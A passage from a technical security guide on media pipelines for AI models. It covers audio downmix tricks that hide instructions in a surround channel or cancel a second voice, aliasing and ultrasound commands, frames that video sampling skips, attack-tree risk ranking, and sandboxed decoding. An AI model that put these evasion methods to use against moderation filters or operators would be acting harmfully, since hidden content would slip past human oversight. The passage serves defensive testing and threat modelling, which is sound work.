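Turning off token merging helped more, raising average detection from 4.8% to 11.0% in a test with two of the filters and the two attacks that affect every frame. The largest gain was 28 percentage points, for pornography in VideoLLaMA3. This supports the claim that merging tokens loses evidence, but the models still missed 89% of the videos. The study tested only harmful videos and counted refusals to answer as detections, so a filter that made a model flag or refuse every video would have scored well.

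### Mixing several channels into one

Audio pipelines can also discard something that people notice. This can happen when software averages the two channels of a stereo recording. Let s be ordinary speech and v a second voice. If the left channel contains s + v and the right contains s − v, their average is

[(s + v) + (s − v)]/2 = s.

The second voice cancels out when the channels are averaged. If s is 0.2 and v is 0.3 at some instant, the channels contain s + v = 0.5 and s − v = −0.1, and the model receives their average, 0.2. A person with headphones hears the second voice because each ear gets its own channel. A phone with one speaker may also average the channels, so not every listener would hear it.

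An older version of vLLM's audio code offered four ways to combine channels. If the first channel's sample is 0.5 and the second's is -0.1, averaging them gives 0.2, adding them gives 0.4, and keeping either the first channel or the larger value gives 0.5. Keeping only the first channel prevents the two from cancelling each other but loses anything that exists only in the second.

Surround sound allows the opposite attack, in which the model receives something that listeners don't. A common format has six channels: left, right, centre, two surround channels and a low-frequency effects (LFE) channel for deep bass. When software mixes these into one channel, the international standard ITU-R BS.775 gives the centre a weight of 1, left and right about 0.71 each, and the surround channels 0.5 each. Players often leave out the LFE channel, but a plain average gives all six channels, including the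 LFE, a weight of 1/6.

An attacker could therefore put normal speech in the front channels and spoken instructions in the LFE channel. The file would need a format such as WAV, which can store the full range of sound in any channel. Dolby Digital keeps only bass in the LFE channel, so speech there would be unintelligible.

vLLM's *Downmix Implementation Differences as Attack Vectors Against Audio AI Models* (2026) describes this mismatch, CVE-2026-34760. vLLM loaded sound with librosa, a Python library that averages channels by default. The advisory warns that moderation systems may miss prohibited content in the LFE channel, but this seems to be the wrong way round, since a system that averages the channels does receive that content. Hidden instructions are a more plausible risk, as is noise that listeners don't hear but that stops the model from recognising speech in the front channels.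 The advisory doesn't report an experiment with either.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2299* (2026) rates it 7.1. The scores differ only because GitLab treats the attack as difficult and OSV treats it as easy. Creating the file is easy, but the attacker also needs a service that accepts surround sound and uses the result for something important.

NIST's *CVE-2026-34760 Detail* (2026), the official US record, lists version 0.18.0 of vLLM as the fix. According to the advisory, the fix was to remove librosa. Version 0.18.0 probably didn't solve the problem, because its published code still loads audio with librosa. By November 2026, vLLM had replaced librosa with three other decoders, but its media loader still averages the channels whichever decoder it uses. Operators who need standard mixing should do it before sending the file to vLLM.

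A video can also contain several soundtracks, for example in different languages. One of vLLM's three decoders always takes the first, while a video player may choose according to the viewer's language or a default setting in the file. An attacker could use this to give the model a harmless soundtrack and viewers a different one. A service can prevent this by rejecting files with more than one soundtrack or by checking all of them.

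### Changing the sample rate

A recording with 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to half that number, or 8 kHz. If a program lowers the sample rate just by discarding samples, higher tones don't disappear but turn into lower ones. This is aliasing, the effect behind image-scaling attacks. At 16,000 samples a second, sample number n of a 15 kHz tone is

cos(2π × 15,000n/16,000) = cos(2πn − 2π × 1,000n/16,000) = cos(2π × 1,000n/16,000).

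The 2πn is a whole number of turns, so it drops out and leaves exactly the samples of a 1 kHz tone. A 17 kHz tone produces the same samples.

An attacker could shift speech above 16 kHz, where many adults hear little, and save the audio at 48,000 samples a second. A program that kept every third sample would move the speech back to its normal range before the model received it. A proper resampler first applies a low-pass filter that removes everything above 8 kHz, including the shifted speech. The standard resampling functions in librosa, SciPy and FFmpeg apply such a filter, so the risk is mainly in custom code that skips samples without filtering.

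A mistake in the sample rate can also distort ordinary speech. An optional resampling method in the older vLLM code used whole-number division. When converting 44,100 samples a second to 16,000, it rounded the required factor of 2.76 down to 2 and produced 22,050. A model that expected 16,000 would treat ten seconds of speech as 13.8 seconds, with every pitch 27% lower. At 48,000 samples a second the division is exact, so tests that used only files at that rate would not have revealed the fault. An attacker could make speech harder to recognise by choosing a sample rate that triggers the fault.

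### Commands that only the microphone receives

The mismatch can begin in the microphone, before there is a file. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated DolphinAttack, which sends voice commands to phones and smart speakers as ultrasound that people can't hear. It works because a microphone's output is mostly proportional to the sound it receives but includes a small part proportional to the square of that sound. When tones of 25 and 26 kHz arrive together, squaring their sum produces a new tone at the difference, 1 kHz.

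The researchers used the same effect to carry whole spoken commands on ultrasound. In one demonstration, they made Siri start a FaceTime call. The attack worked only at distances of less than two metres.

Filtering before resampling doesn't stop this attack, because the microphone has already shifted the command to ordinary speech frequencies. Someone who played back the recording could hear the command, even though people in the room heard nothing. The attack threatens applications that listen through a live microphone, while the channel and sample-rate problems are more relevant to uploaded files.

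### Checks for safety decisions

An operator should choose the sampling rate based on the shortest event that matters. If that event lasts two seconds, one frame a second is a reasonable minimum. The sampler should also start at a random offset, so that an attacker who knows the rule can't be sure of avoiding the sampled frames. A random offset isn't enough if the rate is too low, since 16 frames from a two-minute video would still miss a two-second clip about 75% of the time.

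The video model may also overlook a harmful frame even when the sampler selects it. An image classifier can examine each frame separately, before any prompt-guided selection, and the application can send suspicious parts to the video model as short clips. A four-second event fills 3% of a two-minute video but half of an eight-second clip. None of the three video studies tested this combination, so an operator should first test it with harmless inserts.

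For audio, the application should make one copy with standard channel weights, a low-pass filter and the model's sample rate, and use that copy everywhere. The standard weights count left and right equally, so opposite signals in the two channels still cancel when mixed. For safety decisions, the service should also transcribe each channel separately.

A few test files can reveal most of these faults.

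| Test file | Correct result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute video with a two-second coloured clip, at many positions | At least one coloured frame every time | No coloured frame at some positions |
| Stereo file with a second voice in opposite phase | The words of both voices | Only the first voice |
| Six-channel WAV file with a different word in each channel | The words that a standard player makes audible | An extra word from the LFE channel |
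| 17 kHz tone at 48,000 samples a second | Silence | A 1 kHz tone |
| Ten-second 1 kHz tone at 44,100 samples a second | The same tone for ten seconds | A 726 Hz tone for 13.8 seconds |

The service should also save the exact frames and audio that the model received, with each frame's timestamp, to help a reviewer understand why the model gave its answer. The reviewer also needs the original file, because someone who sees only the sampled frames will miss the same clips the model missed.

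## Mapping and ranking the attacks with an attack tree

A reviewer who has followed a file through the pipeline has a long list of possible attacks, from forged web addresses to skipped video frames, and usually can't address them all at once. An attack tree helps rank them. It starts with an attacker's goal, breaks it down into the steps that lead there, and lets the reviewer estimate how much each fix would help.

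### Schneier's method

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made attack trees widely known through a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), which explained the method with a locked safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. An OR node below it joins alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. An AND node joins steps that the attacker needs together. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The branches end in leaves, which are steps simple enough to judge on their own.

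The reviewer gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum:

cost(OR) = min(c₁, …, cₙ)

cost(AND) = c₁ + … + cₙ.

Leaves can also have probabilities. If they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one step doesn't change the chance of another, the rules are

p(AND) = p₁ × … × pₙ

p(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

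The OR rule works out the chance that every alternative fails and subtracts it from 1.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten the person for that amount instead. The benefit of a countermeasure therefore depends on the attacker's next best option.

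The values also depend on the attacker. Schneier points out that bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Similarly, a spammer attacking a media service wants a cheap method that works thousands of times, whereas a group that wants customer data may pay for a single working exploit.

Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Users argued about the length of its encryption keys, but the tree showed that recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking even the shorter keys. Adversarial examples may be a similar case in machine learning. They attract a lot of research, but an attacker can often get the same wrong answer with a transparent picture and simple arithmetic.

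### A tree for a moderation service

This example uses a hypothetical service that checks photos and videos before a social network publishes them. Its reviewer is worried about two attacker goals: running code on the server and getting forbidden content past the check. The probabilities, costs and losses are all invented for illustration. Each probability is the chance that a skilled attacker completes a step in one serious attempt.

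- Run code on the server (AND)
  - A hostile file reaches the decoder: 0.9
  - The decoder has an exploitable flaw: 0.3
  - The attacker defeats address protection (ASLR): 0.5
- Get forbidden content past the check (OR)
  - Transparency hides it from the model: 0.5
  - Resizing hides it from the model: 0.3
  - Frame sampling skips it: 0.4

The attacker must complete all three steps to run code, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. A sandbox, which limits what a compromised program can reach, adds a fourth step. If the attacker has a 0.05 chance of escaping it, the overall chance falls to about 0.007.

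In an AND branch, making any step ten times harder makes the whole attack ten times harder, so the reviewer can work on whichever step is easiest to change.

| Change | Chance of running code |
|---|---|
| None | 0.135 |
| Fewer formats and codecs, which lowers the chance of an exploitable flaw to 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Sandbox | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.002 |

The sandbox is the better single choice here. It also has the advantage of working against flaws that nobody has found yet.

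For forbidden content, any one of the three methods is enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.79.

| Problems fixed | Chance that forbidden content passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Resizing | 0.70 |
| Skipped frames | 0.65 |
| Transparency | 0.58 |
| Transparency and resizing | 0.40 |
| Transparency and skipped frames | 0.30 |

Fixing transparency lowers the attacker's probability of success by 0.21, more than any other single repair, but the attacker would still succeed more than half the time. Fixing skipped frames as well lowers it by another 0.28, and fixing resizing removes the remaining 0.30. Because each repair helps more than the one before, it makes sense to plan and budget for all three together.

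Changes that deal with several leaves at once also do better in the table. If the service makes one opaque copy of each picture at the model's input size, using area averaging, it largely deals with both transparency and resizing. That lowers the result to about 0.40, compared with 0.58 for fixing transparency alone.

Ranking the attacks by cost can produce a different order. Suppose hiding content costs an attacker $20 with transparency, $50 with resizing and $10 with skipped frames. Fixing transparency leaves the cheapest attack at $10, while fixing the frame sampling raises it to $20. Probability is the better guide if the concern is a determined person who will try everything to publish one video. Cost is more useful against spammers, although a rise from $10 to $20 probably wouldn't stop many of them.

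Running code is far more expensive. If uploading the file is free, developing the exploit costs $20,000 and defeating address protection costs $10,000, the total is $30,000. A sandbox that costs $50,000 to escape raises the total to $80,000.

Schneier recommends a separate tree for each goal. Putting both goals under one root would make the sandbox seem almost useless, because it lowers the chance that an attacker achieves at least one goal only from 0.82 to 0.79, even though it makes the worst outcome 20 times less likely.

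To compare the goals, we also need to estimate the harm. If an attacker who runs code costs the company $2 million and one forbidden video costs it $10,000, the expected losses per attempt are $270,000 and $7,900. The sandbox should therefore come first, even though forbidden content is much more likely to get through. The sandbox cuts the expected loss from running code to $13,500. Forbidden videos could then easily become the more expensive problem, because people may upload them every day.

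### When two leaves share a flaw

The probability rules can give badly wrong answers if the leaves are not independent. Suppose the service uses the same image library to prepare pictures for the model and to make thumbnails, and there is a 0.3 chance that the library has an exploitable flaw. A reviewer who draws these uses as two OR branches and treats them as independent gets 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51. The correct probability is 0.3, because both routes depend on the same flaw.

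This mistake overstates the risk here, but in an AND branch it makes a service look safer than it is. Suppose two moderation models each have a 0.5 chance of missing a picture hidden with transparency, and the service publishes a picture only if both approve it. Multiplying the two gives a 0.25 chance that both miss it. But if both models receive their pictures from one loader that discards the alpha channel, they fail together, and the chance is 0.5. Buying the second model from another company may not help much, because nearly all the systems that Xia and Chen tested had this fault.

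The reviewer can solve the problem by drawing the shared library once and connecting both routes to it. One node then has two parents, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. In such a graph, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 security methods based on these graphs, including Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one event changes once another has happened. Bayesian networks suit partial dependence, such as two decoders that share some code, but the reviewer has to estimate more probabilities.

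A related problem is that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has a 0.5 chance of defeating address protection and can try five times, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.97. The chance of running code without a sandbox then rises from 0.135 to 0.26. It doesn't rise further because more attempts can't create a flaw in a decoder that has none. Each probability should therefore be listed with the number of attempts it assumes. The chance of defeating address protection should be set higher for a server that restarts automatically after every crash than for one that blocks the sender.

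### Guesses, gaps and old trees

Any specific probability that a particular decoder has an exploitable flaw, such as 0.3, is a guess. Security advisories list only the flaws that people have found, so they are a poor basis for estimating the rest. An attack tree filled with such guesses can produce a precise but nearly meaningless result.

One reply is to use ranges instead of single estimates. Suppose the reviewer accepts any value from 0.7 to 1 for reaching the decoder, 0.1 to 0.6 for a flaw, 0.2 to 0.9 for address protection and 0.01 to 0.2 for the sandbox. The ranges for hiding content are 0.2 to 0.8 for transparency, 0.1 to 0.5 for resizing and 0.2 to 0.7 for skipped frames.

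| Attack | All low values | Original values | All high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code without a sandbox | 0.014 | 0.135 | 0.54 |
| Run code with a sandbox | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| Get forbidden content past the check | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

These ranges are very wide, but with a sandbox, running code is less likely than getting forbidden content through, whichever values within the ranges are correct. Without a sandbox, the ranges overlap, so the reviewer can't be sure which is more likely.

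The high values are unlikely to all be right at once, and a simulation can account for this. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool in which experts enter best and worst cases for the loss from an incident and the number of incidents, along with their confidence. The tool draws 100,000 random combinations from the resulting distributions and reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic loss. The evaluation tested whether people could use the tool to produce sensible threat models, so it doesn't show that the predicted losses are accurate. A simulation also can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

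A sensitivity check changes one leaf at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Moving transparency from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance that forbidden content passes from 0.66 to 0.92. The same check gives a range of 0.72 to 0.90 for skipped frames and 0.73 to 0.85 for resizing. Transparency is therefore the most useful leaf to learn more about.

Estimates for a media pipeline are easier to test than those for Schneier's safe. A reviewer can upload a PNG with a transparent area and look at the pixels the model receives, but can't easily test whether an employee would accept a bribe. An hour of testing may be more useful than a long discussion about whether 0.5 should be 0.4. If the loader handles every kind of transparency correctly, the leaf's value is close to 0 and the result falls to 0.58. If it discards the alpha channel, the value is close to 1 and the other two leaves hardly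 matter.

Missing branches are harder to deal with than uncertain numbers. If the team fixes all three leaves, the formula gives a zero chance that forbidden content passes, which can't be right. The model may still receive a forbidden frame and fail to recognise it, as the video models that Cao and colleagues tested usually did. An attacker could also take over a moderator's account. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else, asking for additions and repeating this as necessary, possibly over several months. The reviewer can also add a leaf for attacks that nobody has thought of. Setting it to 0.1 is another guess, but it would keep the result from falling below 0.1 after the three repairs.

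Trees also go out of date, and nobody can redraw one after every code change. A reasonable rule is to redraw it when a change adds a format, decoder, download route, resizing method, model or defence. Re-encoding every upload, for example, is a defence that removes many leaves but adds one for flaws in the encoder, like the one in Pillow's TIFF code.

The values can change even when the service stays the same. Hacktron's experience with AI agents suggests that $20,000 could soon be too high an estimate for developing an exploit. If developing one cost $4,000, the cost of running code without a sandbox would fall from $30,000 to $14,000.

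### Measured values for attacks on models

For attacks on the model itself, a reviewer can replace some of the guesses with experiments. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) adapts attack trees to evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples against a trained classifier. Its trees separate the method of calculating the adversarial example from the ordinary steps needed to use it, such as putting stickers on a road sign.

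A method's value is its measured error rate (how often its examples fool the classifier) multiplied by a number for how easy the method is to use. Yamaguchi and Aoki chose 0.9 for methods in a ready-made software library and 0.7 for others. An attack scenario's value is the value of its best method multiplied by the probabilities of all the ordinary steps. For example, a library method that fools the classifier 80% of the time has a value of 0.72. If the attacker also needs two ordinary steps with probabilities of 0.1 each, the scenario has a value of 0.0072.

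Higher in the tree, they use an average weighted by how often attackers take each route. This differs from the usual OR rule because it makes a different assumption about the attacker. The next table applies three possible rules to the forbidden content branch of the moderation service.

| What the attacker does | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every method | 1 minus the product of the failures | 0.79 |
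| Uses only the best method | Largest value | 0.50 |
| Picks a method at random | Average | 0.40 |

None of these rules is wrong, but a result means little unless the reviewer states which one produced it.

Yamaguchi and Aoki also calculate the fewest queries an attacker must send to the model. They follow Schneier's cost rules, taking the lowest count among alternatives and adding the counts for steps that are all required.

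To build a tree, they first list the known attack methods and note four properties of each: whether it is digital or physical, whether the attacker tailors it to one input, whether the calculation takes one step or many, and how much the attacker must know about the model. They then write attack scenarios and match each with the methods that fit. A sticker scenario, for instance, can use only methods that work on physical objects. Finally, they turn each scenario into a branch using a fixed pattern, which helps people who know security but not machine learning, or machine learning but not security.

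In the road sign example, an attacker wants a car to misread a stop sign. Four methods led to seven scenarios and a tree of 68 nodes. The calculated probability was 0.0000539, about 1 in 19,000. Among the attacks that required no inside knowledge of the model, the one with the fewest queries took 215.

That probability shouldn't reassure drivers, because Yamaguchi and Aoki gave the ordinary steps values between 0.01 and 0.1, and two steps at 0.01 are enough to reduce a scenario's probability to 1 in 10,000. The method is more useful for comparing defences within one tree, as they did for a classifier that recognises items of clothing.

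| Defence | Attack probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 | |
| Adversarial training | 0.00158 | +50% |
| Making it harder to train a substitute model | 0.00104 | −1% |
| Making it harder to send queries | 0.000538 | −49% |
| Limiting the number of queries | 0.0000279 | −97% |
| Adversarial training and a query limit | 0.0000131 | −99% |

Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, made the overall result worse. It stopped most attacks prepared on a substitute model, but one query-based method became more successful, and queries were already the easiest route. A reviewer who tested only substitute-model attacks would have concluded that adversarial training worked.

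Yamaguchi and Aoki measured some of these effects and assumed others. They measured the effect of adversarial training by running the attacks on 50 test images. Making queries harder cut the probability by about half mainly because they had halved the value of that leaf. For the query limit, they set the value of every method that needed more than 50 queries to zero, which assumes that blocking an account always stops the attacker. Someone with several accounts might get around the limit, so the 97% reduction is probably too optimistic.

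### Building trees from the pipeline or the code

A reviewer can start with the parts of the system instead of known attack methods. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), Xiong, Buffett and colleagues followed the data through a machine learning pipeline and listed what needs protection: the raw data, the features extracted from them, the training settings, the trained model, and its inputs and outputs. They used this list to derive security objectives, such as protecting the integrity of the raw data. They then mapped the attack surface, drew attack trees against the objectives and used the trees to choose defences.

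This approach makes it harder to forget a whole stage, but the result depends on how finely the reviewer divides the pipeline. Xiong and colleagues use broad stages such as data collection, preprocessing and feature extraction. One of these could cover decoding, orientation, transparency and resizing, so a reviewer might overlook some of them. Xiong's team calls its results preliminary and recommends adding simpler attacks on a system's implementation, including memory overflows on graphics processors. For a media service, it would be better to start with the steps a file goes through.

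Language models can now produce a first draft of an attack tree. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, describes a system that reads an application's source code, lists threats, draws an attack tree for each one and suggests defences. In tests on seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the threats, trees and defences between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

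The system was much worse at matching its attack steps to entries in catalogues of known techniques, and the panel accepted only 29% of those matches. When the team asked the same language model to do the whole job in one request, the panel accepted 63%, so the main problem was the separate matching tool. Leo and colleagues say that experts need to review the output before anyone relies on it. A media team should check in particular whether the draft covers libraries bundled inside other packages, such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg.

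### Starting from the data flow

A data-flow review starts with a diagram of the system rather than an attacker's goal. The reviewer draws the programs, the places where they store data and the connections between them, then marks the trust boundaries, where data pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. For each part, the reviewer considers six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* traces the approach to a paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg in an internal Microsoft journal in April 1999, a few months before Schneier's article.

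| Type of threat | Question for the moderation service | In the example tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone upload a file as another user? | No |
| Tampering | Can the file change between the type check and decoding? | No |
| Repudiation | If a user denies uploading a video, can the service prove it? | No |
| Information disclosure | Do error messages reveal memory addresses? | Only as a way to defeat address protection |
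| Denial of service | Can a small file fill the memory? | No |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a file run code on the server? | Yes |

The example tree misses most of these threats because it covers only two goals. STRIDE is good for finding goals the reviewer didn't think of, and it requires no probabilities.

STRIDE is less helpful with interpretation conflicts. When transparency hides a picture from the model, nobody has altered the file on its way through the system, and every program has stayed within its permissions. A reviewer could count this as tampering, but the six questions don't naturally suggest it. It would help to also ask, for each connection, whether the programs and people on both sides see the same content.

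Researchers have adapted STRIDE to machine learning, but there is little evidence of how well the adaptations work. Von der Assen and colleagues discuss two such studies, in which experts matched threats to the system by hand and tested the approach on a single example.

### Following an attacker through the network

An attack graph shows how an attacker could move from one machine to another. Software such as the open-source program MulVAL can build one from a description of the network, a list of known flaws, and rules stating what each attack requires and achieves. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extended MulVAL with rules for training data, models, and attacks on them.

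Their example is a company with a public website, a prediction service and an internal database that holds training data. The software found two ways to make the model give wrong answers. An attacker could send adversarial examples straight to the prediction service, or could break into the website, use it to reach the database and poison the training data there. The team calculated risk as the chance of success multiplied by a score for the harm:

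adversarial examples: 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2

poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.1.

The calculation ranks adversarial examples first even though poisoning does more harm, because the poisoning attack needs three steps to succeed. This order is fairly stable. Adversarial examples are about four times as likely to succeed, so poisoning would rank first only if it did more than four times as much harm, instead of twice as much.

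The team that maintains the image loader could easily draw a tree that omits the route from the website to the training data. For the moderation service, a graph would also show what an attacker could reach after taking over the decoder, which the example tree doesn't cover.

However, MulVAL gets its information about flaws from public databases and network scanners, so a flaw in a bundled library may never appear in the graph. Drawing a shared component only once also doesn't guarantee a correct probability. The formula that Bitton and colleagues use for alternatives treats them as independent, so one flawed library with two routes to the same goal would still give a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.3.

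### Checking against known attacks

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, and labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. In applications that read media, "Exploit Public-Facing Application" covers attacks on a flawed decoder on a public server, and "Denial of AI Service" covers inputs designed to waste computing power.

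The ATLAS catalogue is most useful for attacks outside the tree's original goals. For example, it has entries for running up the operator's computing bill and for testing an attack on a private copy of the model so that the operator notices nothing until the real attempt.

Its categories are broad, though. "Evade AI Model" includes anything that stops a model from identifying content correctly, and a developer can't use it to find which line of an image loader to fix. The July 2026 release lists that technique only under predictive AI, so a reviewer whose moderation service uses a vision-language model should read the whole catalogue, not just the generative AI entries.

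A catalogue entry also doesn't show whether the attack would work on a particular service. For example, attacks that use the alpha channel pose little risk to a service that accepts only JPEG photos and H.264 video. *FRAME* (2025), a proposal for automated risk assessment, similarly criticizes evaluations that test attacks in isolation and ignore how an operator has set up the system.

ATLAS grows quickly, so its new releases are a useful reminder to update an attack tree. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that the catalogue now has monthly releases.

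The case studies also record the order of events, which an ordinary AND node leaves out. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides an authorised test attack on Microsoft's Azure machine learning service into eight phases. The attackers first gathered public information, later extracted the model and its data, and only then prepared adversarial examples. Order also matters in media attacks. Before attacking vLLM through a video link, the attacker had to send a broken image to obtain a memory address. An operator who notices unusual errors from broken images may be able to stop the attack before the video arrives, but a tree that shows only two required steps doesn't show that opportunity.

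| Method | Starts from | What it finds that a tree may miss | Main weakness for media pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow review with STRIDE | A diagram of the system | Goals nobody had considered, such as denial of service | No natural place for interpretation conflicts |
| Attack graph | Machines, connections and known flaws | Routes from one machine to another | Flaws that scanners don't detect |
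| ATLAS | Known attacks on AI systems | Preparation, later steps and their order | Broad categories |

*Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter with the same title as Schneier's article, presents trees as a way to find threats or to organise threats found by other methods. Organising is probably the better use for a media pipeline. A data-flow diagram shows every route into the decoder, including thumbnails and queued jobs, and the reviewer can draw trees for the few goals that would cause the most harm. Recording the test or source behind each leaf's value helps whoever later changes the resizer know which test to run again.

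## Protecting and testing the whole pipeline

Four protections cover several stages of the pipeline: a sandbox around the decoder, one shared copy of each file, decoders written in safer languages, and confirmation before a model acts. The sandbox should come first, as it did in the attack tree's ranking. It also has the advantage of not changing what the model receives.

### Decoding in a sandbox

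If the decoder runs inside the model server's process, an attacker who takes over the decoder can also read access keys and other users' requests, and can connect to internal machines. The image library glycin, made for the Linux desktop GNOME, avoids this by starting a separate process for each image. The library sends the file's contents to this process through a socket, so the process needs no network access. It receives none of the application's environment variables, where servers often keep passwords. It can read only a few system files, its memory is limited, and a filter called seccomp permits only a fixed list of system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel).

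| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Sending stolen data out, or fetching addresses listed inside a file | Returning a false picture to the application |
| No secrets or other files | Theft of keys and other users' uploads | Access to the attacker's own file |
| New process for each file | Spying on the next user's file, or crashing the whole server | The cost of starting each process |
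| Memory and time limits | Decompression bombs and endless loops | Many files that each stay just within the limits |
| System-call filter | Many ways of attacking the kernel | Flaws in the calls it permits |

Starting a new process for each file would also have disrupted the attack on vLLM through a video link. The attacker used a broken image to obtain a memory address, but a newly started process normally has a different memory layout, so the address would have been useless. The server has to start the program afresh, because a process copied from a running one keeps the same layout.

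Containers on the same machine share one kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape all these restrictions. Dangerzone, a program that converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs, used to rely on an ordinary container without network access or special privileges. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) describes how the project added gVisor, a Google program that sits between the container and the kernel. gVisor handles most system calls itself, and an attacker has to break out of it before reaching Linux. It slows programs that make many system calls, but decoding is mostly arithmetic, so a media service should lose little speed. Virtual machines isolate programs even better, but Dangerzone gave them up because they were hard to maintain on several operating systems. That is less of a problem for a company whose servers all run Linux.

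Parts of a sandbox can be missing without anyone noticing. glycin-ng, a related library, leaves its memory and processor limits off by default, although it lets an application check which protections took effect. It also decodes on a thread that shares the application's memory, so its sandbox depends more on the decoder being free of memory errors. For SVG drawings, glycin can give the decoder access to the file's folder, in case the drawing includes other pictures. On a server that keeps all uploads in one folder, this could expose other users' files.

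### One copy for every program and person

A sandboxed decoder can still return the wrong picture, either because an attacker controls it or because it ignores a display instruction. The service should therefore convert each file once into a canonical form and give that copy to the model, the human reviewer and the safety filter. An attacker who controls the decoder can still make it return a false picture, but all three receive the same one, so the attacker achieves no more than they could have by uploading that picture.

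If a preview, a reviewer's viewer, a filter and a model each decode the original file, any two of them can get different results, which makes six possible mismatches. Converting the file first means all four read a format that leaves almost nothing to interpret.

Dangerzone's internal format is a good model. According to its documentation, the container returns the number of pages, then the width, height and pixels of each page. In a FOSDEM (2025) talk, its developers said they accept only plain pixels because the document may have compromised the sandbox. The receiving program still has to check the dimensions. A width and height of 65,536 multiply to 2³², which wraps round to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and could pass a size check that ignores overflow.

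For video, the canonical form can be the chosen frames with their timestamps and one soundtrack. No program should then transform this copy in its own way. If the filter needs images 512 pixels per side and the model needs 224, the service should make both sizes from the same decoded image, using area averaging.

Conversion doesn't protect the converter, which has to open every hostile file. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that continuous testing found more than 425 security issues in these two image converters, although people had already tested and audited both extensively. The sandbox therefore has to be in place before conversion starts. Dangerzone also rebuilds the PDF in a second sandbox.

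WhatsApp encrypts files from sender to receiver, so it can't convert them on its servers. Instead, its app checks on the user's device whether a file follows its format's rules. WhatsApp adapted an existing MP4 library for this after the 2015 Stagefright flaw exposed Android phones to malicious media files, because users could take months to install a system update (Meta, 2026). The app now also looks for irregular structures that two programs might read differently, and for files with a false extension or media type. These checks keep the original quality, but a file can follow every rule and still contain a transparent picture that a model misreads. A service that can convert files gets stronger protection by doing so.

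How much quality is lost depends on the copy's format and size. Saving a photo as JPEG a second time loses more detail, while PNG or raw pixels preserve what is left after resizing. A 224 by 224 pixel picture takes up only about 150 KB uncompressed, so storage is rarely a problem at that size. The conversion adds some processing, but the pipeline has to decode the file anyway, and sharing one copy means the filter and the model don't each have to decode it.

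The copy lacks some of the original's evidence, including the signed provenance record and many of the camera traces that help detect generated pictures. A service that may need to investigate fraud or abuse should keep the original under a random name, with its hash, in storage that no thumbnail program or search index reads. Investigators can open it in the same kind of sandbox. Originals may contain location data, so the service should restrict access to them and set a date for deletion.

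### Decoders in safer languages

Rust and other memory-safe languages stop a program that tries to write outside a buffer. A common objection to replacing C decoders was that the replacements were too slow, but this no longer applies to PNG. Shnatsel (2026), in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*, reports that Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, has used the Rust decoder image-png by default since August 2025. On 2,848 test images, image-png typically processed 340 million pixels a second on one desktop processor, compared with 180 million for the standard C library libpng. At those speeds, a PNG the size of the receipt photo would take 36 milliseconds to decode instead of 68.

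Mozilla made a Rust decoder a condition for supporting JPEG XL, a newer image format, in Firefox. Mozilla's *Intent to Ship* explains that the existing decoder would have added 100,000 lines of C++ to the browser's attack surface. Google's researchers wrote a Rust version, and Mozilla announced in August 2026 that it intended to ship the format. WhatsApp replaced 160,000 lines of C++ in its media library with 90,000 lines of Rust, and Meta reports that the new version is faster and uses less memory.

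Support varies widely between formats.

| Format | Current state |
|---|---|
| JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP | Rust decoders in glycin, which most GNOME apps now use |
| TIFF | Rust decoder in glycin, with gaps in its support for unusual files in 2025 |
| JPEG 2000 | Rust decoder in glycin |
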